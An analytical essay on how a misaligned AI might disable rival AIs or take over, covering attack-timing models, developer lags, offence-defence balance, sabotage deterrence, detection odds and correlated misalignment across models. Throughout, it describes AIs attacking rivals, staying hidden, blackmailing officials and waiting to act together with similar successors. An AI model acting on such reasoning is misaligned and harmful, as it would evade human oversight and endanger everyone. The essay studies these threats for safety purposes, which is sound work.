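"Winning" here also means only disabling the other AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think the model fits a conflict between an AI and humans, because humans don't go through a takeoff and a cyberattack probably wouldn't disable all of them. They expect such a conflict to look more like a conventional war, which an AI could still have to fight after disabling every rival AI.

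### Whether the leader would attack

In the simple model, the leader always attacks. A real AI would also consider what it might gain or lose. Let *W* be the value it puts on winning, *F* the value of a failed attack, and *N* the value of not attacking. If its chance of success is *p*, attacking has the better expected result when

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

Suppose winning (*W*) is worth 100, not attacking is worth 50, and failing (*F*) is worth 40. The AI attacks if it has more than about a 17% chance of winning. If its rivals would punish failure so severely that *F* falls to 0, it needs more than a 50% chance. If failing is no worse than not attacking, any chance is enough. An AI that gained little from ruling alone would also be more cautious. If *W* is 60 and *F* is 40, it again needs more than a 50% chance.

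The follower has more reason to defend itself than the leader has to attack. Suppose the follower would lose 100 units of value in a successful attack, the leader has a 50% chance of attacking, and a defence has only a 5% chance of being ready in time. Defending is still worthwhile if it uses less than 2.5 units. So a leader that weighs gains and losses may decide against attacking, but a follower that does the same will rarely decide against defending.

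The follower could attack instead, but its late start would then count against it. It succeeds only if

*A* + *L* < *D*

If an attack takes 6 days to develop, a defence takes 2, and the follower is 10 days behind the leader, the leader's attack works because it is ready on day 6, before the follower's defence is ready on day 12. The follower's attack fails because it isn't ready until day 16, and the leader's defence is ready on day 2.

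An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to attack. In the example, if it thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower, its estimated chance of success drops from 100% to 50%. If failure would also leave it undefended and cost it everything it values, *F* is 0, and the chance of success it needs to justify attacking rises from 17% to 50%. Attacking then no longer looks better than staying out of trouble, and defending looks better than both.

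Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' abilities. Political scientists often argue that states, by contrast, avoid war more easily when each knows how strong the others are. But states can use this knowledge to negotiate. The model leaves out negotiation, so the advice could backfire if AIs can make deals.

Extra rivals make attacking even less attractive. The leader has to satisfy *A* < *L* + *D* for each of them, so the rival that can defend itself soonest sets the deadline. Suppose again that an attack takes 6 days and that the lag and the defence add up to 12 days. If the leader has to divide its resources between two such rivals, each attack might take 12 days, which is just too slow.

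More projects also tend to shorten the lag. But they make it harder for humans to prevent dangerous AIs or catch them in time, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't conclude that more projects are safer overall.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models in turn held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

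A company can keep the lead for longer than any one of its models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported 17 changes in the lead, but some of these were from one OpenAI model to another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. In Epoch's data, OpenAI also led from June to November 2025, a period in which it released o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Globaia, a website that presents the same index, counts 12 changes from one company to another between GPT-4 and the record of November 2026, so each turn in the lead lasted a little over three months on average.

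Some of the changes are too small to mean much, because Epoch counts any increase in the top score. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 in October 2026. A newer statistical method gives a 72% chance that Astra is the more capable of the two, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

A gap in points can be misleading, as the newest scores show. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. That put it five points ahead, or about four months of progress at that rate. But Zvi reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score the same month. OpenAI must have been working on its model for some time, so Anthropic was probably never four months ahead.

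The choice of index also matters. On another widely used index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 took the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The new Astra was three points behind Fable.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must have a strictly higher score to count as having caught up. The average gap in score was 8 points, which is also about six months of progress at 15 points a year. A similar study in October 2025 found a lag of three months.

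A model's hacking ability matters more for a takeover than its general score. Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, October 2026) reported that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, while the best closed models scored 171. GLM-5.3 was about level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier. Some models had taken only a few of the tests, so the comparison is rough.

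| Follower | Leader | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability | Closed models | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | Closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models, general ability | American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, which found that American companies had built every leading model since 2023.

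Leading American companies seem to be a few weeks to a few months apart, with Chinese and open-weight developers behind them. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, if the nearest rival is 60 days behind, the leader has 60 days to disable it, plus however long the rival takes to prepare a defence. That leaves plenty of time for a cyberattack but little time to build an army.

### What release dates leave out

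Release dates show when customers got a model, which can be months after the company finished it. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while the follower finishes an equally good one in May and releases it in June. The releases are two months apart, but the real lag is four months. If the follower waits longer than the leader to release its model, release dates overstate the lag.

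Companies often have better models than they sell. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public two weeks later. Zvi noted in *AI #192* that about two weeks after that, Google announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon without letting the public use it. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Public rankings may therefore be least informative about hacking, where hidden ability would be most dangerous.

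The lag between unreleased models matters most for a takeover, because an AI could start pursuing its own goals inside the company that built it, before any customer had access. It could also use its developer's computers to plan an attack while public rankings showed the company in second place.

But secrets leak, which shortens the lag. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Whoever steals a model's weights immediately catches up to the stolen version. The leader then starts to pull away again, unless the thief can keep stealing or do research just as fast.

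A thief also needs chips to run the model. Bogaart and her co-authors report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A thief with a seventh of the chips could run only a seventh as many copies. If the stolen model is misaligned, the thief has gained another copy of the AI that needs stopping rather than an AI that would oppose it.

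Competitors can also copy a model without stealing its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Zvi reported massive fraudulent distillation of OpenAI's models and said that the company had fixed the flaw in the service it sells to developers. Security testers also got into Anthropic's workplace messaging system, and spies who did the same could learn a lot about training methods.

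Shared suppliers also affect the lag. Anthropic arranged $63 billion of debt for TPUs, chips designed by Google, one of its main competitors. If several companies buy similar chips at about the same time, none of them gets far ahead on hardware. But a supplier can give one customer priority or cut another off. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply, so a shortage would probably leave Chinese developers further behind. If the leading AI's developer controlled the supply, the AI might not need to attack its rivals, because it could persuade the company to sell them fewer chips.

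### Whether automated research would widen the gap

All these lags come from a period when people have done most AI research, or at least directed it. If AIs take over the research, whether the gap widens depends on what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, especially on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

A single number, *r*, can represent this. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research behind it doubles. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If AIs do all the research and the number of chips stays the same, each doubling takes

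2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is more than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1. The table shows what happens to a follower with a three-month lag if the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Months for the first four doublings | Leader's advantage in efficiency after four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 1.03 times |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1.4 times |
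| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 2.5 times |

The follower is three months behind in every row, but the leader's advantage almost disappears in the first row and keeps growing in the last. The rows are illustrations, not forecasts. They leave out the time and chips that experiments need, which might slow progress even if AIs had plenty of good ideas. They also leave out the physical limits that would eventually stop the doublings.

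The evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is mixed. Fable 5.2's score was above the trend for recent models. Bogaart and her co-authors link it to the debate about AI-assisted research but point out that it is a single result. The earlier acceleration, from about 8 points a year to about 15, happened around the time companies started building models that reason at length before answering, so progress can speed up without AIs doing the research.

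Epoch also tested how well AIs could do its own work. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks, with about the same information a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best models did well at programming and data analysis but worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting results, which are a large part of AI research. However, the tests came before Fable 5.2, and AI companies can give models many more attempts and much more supervision than Epoch did.

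Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared, and OpenAI has published graphs on how much AI is accelerating its research. Both suggest heavy use of AI, but heavy use doesn't always mean much faster progress, because the remaining human work can limit the overall speed. If AIs do 80% of the work 100 times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job gets done less than five times as fast.

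Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

### What a two-month lead could become

Suppose automated research makes progress ten times faster once a company's AI reaches a certain level, and the leader gets there two months before its nearest rival. In those two months, the leader makes 20 months of ordinary progress. At the recent rate of 15 points a year, that is 25 points on Epoch's index, roughly the difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Once the rival reaches the same level, it speeds up too. It stays two months behind, and the gap on the index stops growing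 unless the leader speeds up again.

Followers might also speed up sooner, because they can buy the leader's older models, read published research and learn from leaks. If a follower in the same position, two months behind, progresses at four times the ordinary rate, it reaches the leader's starting point in two weeks, while the leader makes only five months of ordinary progress. So the same starting lag could leave a gap of 5 or 20 months, depending on how much of the acceleration the leader can keep to itself.

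Even a lead worth 20 months of ordinary progress might not be enough to win if part of the attack involves physical work. Suppose an attack needs 100 days of planning and hacking and 200 days of construction, while a defence needs 50 days of software work. If AI makes everything but the construction ten times faster, the attack takes 210 days and the defence takes 5. A rival 60 days behind, which is 20 months of progress at the ordinary speed, would have its defence ready on day 65, long before the attack was complete. If the attack needed no construction, it would take only 10 days and the leader would win easily.

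People who expect a small lead to be decisive often assume that superintelligent AI would quickly speed up physical work too, for example with robots or nanotechnology. JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that such predictions rarely seriously analyse how hard the technology would be to build, according to a summary of their essay in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) argues that returns to intelligence may diminish, so an AI twice as capable as its rivals may have much less than twice their power. He thinks a world with many powerful AIs is more likely than one with a single winner because of these diminishing returns, the physical limits on hardware and the small gaps between competitors.

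This is a reasonable argument against a sudden physical conquest. It is weaker if the AI takes over existing factories and weapons instead of building its own, because the attack then takes much less time and a short lead is more likely to be enough.

### Measurements that would help

The real lag between companies would be easier to measure if outsiders could give each company's best unreleased model the same secret tests as soon as its training ended. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has started letting some outside evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators with similar access to several companies could compare their models directly.

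Zvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It could show, before a model reaches the public, whether progress is speeding up. Companies would have to use the same text for the comparison to be fair, and the measure would miss abilities that models gain in later training.

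Measuring the lag repeatedly would show whether followers are keeping pace. Suppose research becomes five times faster. If a follower's lag falls from two months to about 12 days, the gap in ability hasn't grown. If the lag stays at two months, the follower is now ten months behind at the old pace of progress. Companies could also estimate *r* by keeping the number of chips fixed, increasing the amount of AI research and recording how much more efficient their software becomes.

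None of this would show how long an attack or a defence takes. To find out, researchers could time AIs as they break into copies of real networks while other AIs try to repair them. The results would have to include the time hospitals, banks and power companies take to install the repairs, since a repair doesn't protect a network until it is installed.

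## Whether defenders can withstand or deter an attack

An AI with a long enough lead to attack its rivals could still fail. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or survive an attack. Whether another powerful AI actor helps protect against attacks or adds to the danger depends largely on this balance.

If one successful attack would ruin everyone, each new actor is another possible source of ruin. In an invented example, each actor has a 5% chance of attacking, and half of all attacks succeed when there are two actors. The chance of at least one successful attack is about 5%. With ten actors, that chance rises to 22% if the extra actors do nothing to stop attacks, but falls to about 0.1% if each one halves an attacker's chance of success.

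A new actor can make the world safer even if it is only modestly good at defence. When successful attacks are rare, a third actor makes the world safer if it cuts every actor's chance of a successful attack by more than a third, while an eleventh needs to cut it by only about 9%. But if no defence works, a new actor can't achieve even a 9% cut.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend spreading a technology widely if it mainly helps defenders and restricting it if it helps attackers cause a catastrophe. They think AI often helps attackers more, at least in biology and in attacks on power grids and water systems.

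### The security dilemma

The offense-defense balance also affects how many actors want to attack. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states arm in response, which can start an arms race even if nobody wants a war. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) summarises his argument that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier, because each state has more to fear from the others and more reason to strike first.

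The dilemma is also worse when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. This is a particular problem with AI, because a model trained to find and repair software flaws could also use them to break in.

Easier attacks don't always make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they spend heavily on arms and fight large wars. A very large advantage for attackers makes war likely, but the wars are shorter and cheaper. That benefit matters little if the war ends in a takeover that nobody can reverse.

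The balance between attack and defence can also depend on which side attacks. An essay on the blog The Course Correct imagines a country that would have to spend three times as much to invade its neighbour as the neighbour would spend on defence. The neighbour, however, could attack for a sixth of what the first country would need to defend itself. The first country may therefore strike first, because it is at an even greater disadvantage when defending than when attacking. Two AI companies could be in the same position if each has well-protected computers but depends on a power supply that the other could easily disable.

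### Finding flaws and repairing them

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that whether a technology favours attack or defence can depend on how much both sides invest. In their models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their cyberattack model is simple. A computer system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, with neither number higher than *N*. If the two search independently, the expected number of flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't is

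*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Here is what happens in a system with ten flaws if both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more ways in. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and most of those the attacker finds have already been fixed.

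Extra AI actors can help a lot in this model. If three defenders each independently find half of the flaws and share what they find, together they find 87.5%. An attacker that also finds half then has about 0.6 usable flaws, compared with 2.5 if there were only one defender. But if the defenders keep their discoveries secret to use as weapons, the extra actors make things worse.

The defenders have to be very thorough, though. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 99% of them, the attacker still has about ten that the defender missed, and one may be enough. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, whereas real software changes all the time. But Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, who will already have repaired the ones the attacker would have used.

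The same pattern appears in ground invasions because a front line has a limited length. A defender with too few troops leaves gaps that an attacker can exploit, but one with enough can hold the whole line. France did not extend its fortifications on the German border along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

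Defence doesn't catch up in every kind of conflict. If an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship, and the ship fires one interceptor at each with an 80% chance of hitting it, two missiles get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think defensive swarms of drones might manage it, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

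### The balance by domain

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) estimated the current balance between offense and defense in several domains and considered how advanced AI might change it. They call the estimates speculative and used AI to help write part of the text, so their table is best read as a list of estimates to check.

| Domain | Current balance | What could help defenders | Main uncertainty |
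|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Faster detection and treatment | Whether defences can keep pace with new diseases |
| Cyber | Moderately favours attack | Automatic repairs and mathematical proofs that code is safe | How quickly people adopt them |
| Information, at scale | Unclear, may favour attack | Tools for checking claims and sources | Whether truth tends to win |
| Information, one person at a time | Unclear | AI advisers that spot manipulation | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
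| Conventional force | Depends on the situation | Surveillance, stronger buildings and defences against drones | Speed of response, and new weapons |

Biology looks worst for defenders because a disease spreads by itself while people are still working on a cure. According to The Course Correct, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks attackers have the advantage, but he thinks future technology could change this. OpenAI has started a programme called Rosalind Biodefense to speed up defensive work. An AI may also be more willing than a state to use biological weapons, because it can't catch the disease and doesn't have to worry, as a state does, about its own people being infected.

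GPT-6 Cyber found flaws in Firefox that could have helped an attacker or a defender, depending on who got the model first. Open-weight models are about half a year behind at this work, so defenders with early access have about that long to fix flaws before anyone can download a comparable model.

That may be long enough for a web browser, which updates itself every few weeks, but it is much too short for many power stations and water systems. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators can leave flaws unrepaired for years or even decades, because the equipment has to keep running or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. So a defender may find every flaw, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, and still be unable to repair them all.

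Persuasion is harder to judge. A defensive AI could warn its user about a misleading argument, but the warning only helps if the user listens. Whether defenders can withstand conventional force depends on who has the factories and how quickly defenders can build and deploy what they need.

Barten and Martin favour several imperfect layers of defence, so that one layer can stop what another misses. This works well if the attacker has to get through all of them. Three independent layers that each stop 70% of attacks let only 2.7% through. But if each defence instead guards a separate route to a takeover, an attacker that can try all three routes has a 66% chance of success. In the extreme case, which Barten and Martin call the "single domain theorem", if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover, the other defences don't matter.

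Defenders also have to obey the law. A security company's AI can protect its clients' computers but usually can't break into an attacker's. An AI working for the police can act only in its own country and only after a crime, while an army's AI could start a war by acting abroad. A misaligned AI can steal money, take over other people's computers and blackmail officials. Barten and Martin acknowledge that lawful defenders have advantages too, such as public trust and help from the authorities. These help substantially in a conflict lasting months, but a defender that has to wait for a court order can't respond in time to an attack that takes minutes.

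### Buterin and Kokotajlo on surviving an attack

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argued that the AI 2027 scenario made it too easy for Consensus-1, the AI in its worse ending, to kill almost everyone. The scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, the year before the attack, and Buterin thought a world with such advanced medicine would also have much better defences against disease. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories, the second strongest could install air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

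He estimated that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, rapid testing and quarantine by a factor of three, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, or 18 combined. Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so with these measures the average would fall below one and outbreaks would die out. If the factors were only 2, 1.5 and 1.2, each infected person would still infect about four others. Whether outbreaks die out therefore depends on how many buildings have the filters and how many people take the tests.

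Buterin also expected cybersecurity to favour defenders eventually, because developers could use AI to find flaws before releasing their software. He argued that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for essential systems, they were probably less powerful than the scenario claimed. He wanted people to guard against persuasion with loyal AI advisers that ran on their own devices. Politicians, officials and key company staff would need these first.

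His case holds only if the AI trying to take over does not control local security forces everywhere, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. The first condition is the most important for a world with many AIs, because a hundred police forces provide little protection if they all take advice from the same system.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that Buterin's defences could prevent a sudden, total defeat but not a later one. France, for example, might protect its power grid and computer networks from a superintelligent hacker, but it would then have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

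Kokotajlo also asked who would build the defences. In the scenario's worse ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to its user. He imagined OpenBrain and DeepCent absorbing or defeating their competitors, which the scenario doesn't spell out. The two companies' AIs could then fund many impressive defensive projects but neglect the few that would stop a takeover. Tom Davidson suggested that human experts could list the best defences themselves and check what the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubted that OpenBrain's staff would agree on what an omission meant, although he accepted that the check could work if the whole company distrusted its AI.

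Buterin and Kokotajlo also agreed on several points. Buterin accepted that a biological war would be extremely dangerous, that his defences didn't cover every weapon in the scenario, and that his arguments were stronger if AI took longer to arrive. He also said that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. Kokotajlo accepted that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. He agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack if a friendly AI of similar strength was helping, and that hostility to open-weight AI had become riskier.

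Much of the remaining disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson is about how quickly power would concentrate. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. Davidson thought six months would be fine, because both a takeover and the physical defences against it would take years. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during the fastest progress and at least one had an aligned AI. The leading companies are about that close now, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months.

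Buterin's point about deterrence is more convincing than his hope of a successful defence. An AI that already has a secure and powerful position might not risk it on an attack that would probably fail, even if the defenders couldn't win a long war. But an AI with the larger army may not need a surprise attack. Defences that are technically possible are also often built late. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions brought on by other AIs.

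### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also try to stop a takeover before anyone has an AI capable of it. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others with superintelligent AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They have reason to do this whether they expect the state to keep or lose control of the AI, because either outcome would threaten them.

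Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The threat is believable because large data centres are hard to hide or protect. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and spies or saboteurs could still get in.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, notes that unlike nuclear deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) doesn't rely mainly on retaliation. States act before the danger has fully developed, so they have to know what their rivals are doing. Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that they would know. A state might miss a secret breakthrough or attack a harmless project by mistake.

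Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that intelligence agencies already spy on important technology and that most AI companies have weak security. States could also allow inspections, perhaps by AIs that report only whether a data centre is breaking an agreement. This would help with large data centres in known places, but would help less if better software let developers build dangerous AI with far fewer chips.

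David Abecassis objects that AI could go from automating its own research to superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree to act at an earlier stage if necessary. A government that took two months to notice and decide would be too late on Abecassis's timeline but not on theirs. Setting the limit earlier gives states more time, but it also rules out more useful work and makes an attack harder to justify.

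Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute, argue that threatening to destroy a state's AI programme may not deter the state from pursuing it, because the state would lose about as much by giving the programme up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can limit their threats to the riskiest methods, above all fully automated AI research. A state that avoids those methods keeps the rest of its programme, so it has something to lose. This is a good answer as long as the safer methods don't leave the state far behind.

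The risk of escalation is the hardest objection to answer. A cyberattack on a data centre could lead to a missile strike and then to a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce it. To protect city residents, the original proposal also calls for building data centres far from cities. A state facing domination might attack even without MAIM, but if governments come to see sabotage as normal, they may also attack on weaker evidence. Each extra state able to sabotage a dangerous project raises both the chance of stopping it and the chance of a mistaken attack.

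MAIM also conflicts with ordinary defence because it works only while data centres remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. A misaligned AI could exploit the same vulnerability to disable its rivals, which is how the leader wins in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. Once a misaligned AI has spread to computers in many countries, threatening one state's data centres won't deter it.

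### Discovery and loss

Many powers can live side by side without a ruler if an attacker would probably be found out and would lose a lot as a result. Let *G* be what an AI gains from a successful attack and *L* what it loses if others discover the attack and stop it. If discovery is the only thing that can make the attack fail, attacking doesn't pay when the chance of discovery is more than

*G* / (*G* + *L*)

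If an AI would gain as much from a successful attack as it would lose by being discovered, a 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be 90%. An AI with nothing to lose will attack however good the detectors are, so the other AIs need to give it something worth keeping as well as watch it.

An attacker that has to stay hidden while it copies itself, gathers money and gains control of weapons needs to be lucky at every stage. The security expert Richard Bejtlich called this the intruder's dilemma in 2009. It contrasts with the common view in computer security that an attacker needs to be lucky only once, while defenders need to be lucky every time.

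Extra actors can make the dilemma much worse for the attacker. If a takeover has 20 steps and one observer has a 5% chance of noticing each step, the observer has a 64% chance of discovering the takeover. With three independent observers, the chance of discovery rises to 95%. But if a very capable AI can do everything in one step, the same three observers have only a 14% chance of noticing. Even if they do notice, the AI may already have moved its copies and factories beyond anyone's reach.

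## How alike AI systems are and whether they act together

Three AI systems watching for a takeover are more likely to notice it than one, but only if they don't all miss the same things. They also have to act to stop it. Correlated misalignment is the tendency of different AI systems to be misaligned together because they share methods, data or ancestry. It could cause all three to miss the same signs of a takeover and to let it proceed if they did notice it.

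### What a shared flaw changes

Suppose there are five AI systems, each with a 30% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, at least one system is probably misaligned, but the chance that all five are misaligned is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

Now suppose the developers all use the same training method, and there is a 20% chance that the method has a flaw that misaligns every system. If it has no such flaw, each system has an independent 12.5% chance of being misaligned. Each system's total chance of being misaligned is still 30% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3), but the chances for the group are very different.

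| Misaligned systems | Independent | With a possible shared flaw | When this row matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 83% | 59% | One rogue system is enough for a takeover |
| At least three | 16% | 21% | A takeover needs a majority |
| All five | 0.2% | 20% | Any aligned system can stop the rest |

If one rogue system is enough for a takeover, the possible flaw makes a takeover less likely, because misalignment tends to occur in several systems at once, leaving more worlds with no misaligned systems. If a takeover needs a majority of the systems, the flaw makes it slightly more likely. If a single aligned system could stop all the others, the flaw makes a takeover about 80 times as likely.

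These inputs are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But whatever they are, the chance that all the systems are misaligned can't fall below the chance of a shared flaw, however many systems there are. With ten systems instead of five, the independent figure in the last row drops to 0.0006%, while the shared-flaw figure stays at 20%. In the shared-flaw case, the chance that at least one system is misaligned also rises from 59% to 79%. Adding systems that share a flaw therefore brings most of the danger of extra systems and little of the protection. This weakens Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that a minority of aligned AIs would speak up for humans, because that minority may not exist.

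One advantage of similarity is that testing one system also provides evidence about the others. In the example, finding that one system is misaligned raises the chance that each of the others is misaligned from 30% to 71%. Finding that one is aligned rules out the shared flaw and lowers that chance to 12.5%. Developers with a reliable test could learn a lot from a single failure if they told each other about it.

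### Why leading systems might resemble one another

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that powerful AI systems would probably be very similar, even if many organisations built them and progress was slow. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, he reasoned that training a model costs far more than running it, so whoever trained the first advanced AI would run many copies and adapt them to different jobs. He expected most other organisations to license that AI because it would be cheaper than training their own.

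Some developers would insist on training their own AI, such as a government that didn't trust another country's. But a failed training run would waste a huge amount of money, so Hubinger expected even these developers to copy the method that had already worked. Developers would also use the first advanced AI to help build the next one, which could pass on its alignment or misalignment. Reckless small developers would eventually match the first system, but by then the leading developers would have far more advanced ones.

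One reader compared this to military aircraft. Rival countries' fighter planes usually look much alike because very different designs are rarely close to as good, and countries soon abandon the worse ones.

If Hubinger is right, aligned and misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist at the same time, so humans with aligned AIs would rarely have to fight or bargain with misaligned ones. But people would also be less likely to get a warning from premature takeover attempts. An AI whose successor will have similar goals loses less by being replaced, so it can wait until all the similar systems are ready to act together.

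His prediction about licensing has not held up well, since several American and Chinese companies have paid to train their own leading models. His prediction about copying has held up better, because these companies build the same broad kind of model and some have trained theirs on answers from a competitor's model.

The main argument for expecting AI systems to differ is that developers can start with the same methods and still produce different systems. One commenter expected AIs to share learning algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, the extra training that prepares a general model for a particular job or gives it a particular character. A model that handles insurance claims and one that plans military supplies would be trained on very different examples, and the commenter thought alignment could depend heavily on those examples. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general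 system would only direct it to a task and would not change whether it was really trying to do what people asked.

Later evidence supports the commenter. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned well beyond that task. Late changes in training can therefore greatly affect alignment, and two companies that start with similar models may not end up with equally aligned ones. This diversity isn't always reassuring, because a customer could also make an aligned model misaligned by accident when fine-tuning it.

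The same commenter also asked why misaligned AIs would share a wrong goal. Five systems could all fail to learn what their developers intended and still want five different things. Even copies with identical goals could fight if each wanted resources for itself, just as humans go to war despite being built very much alike. Hubinger accepted that AIs would have some selfish goals of this kind but expected them to be much more uniform than humans. The disagreement matters because a shared flaw is enough to leave no aligned systems that might stop an attack, but it doesn't turn the misaligned ones into a single actor, so they might still have to make a deal with each other.

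### Models that make the same mistakes

Researchers can't yet measure the goals of AI systems directly, but they can measure how often different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to about 14,000. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree when both are right.

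In the smaller group of models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, which mostly faced questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often if they had the same developer or the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. In the smaller group, accuracy had a larger effect than having the same developer.

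A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. If the models do share an origin, a customer who bought both as a safeguard would in effect have bought the same system twice.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Its basic form is

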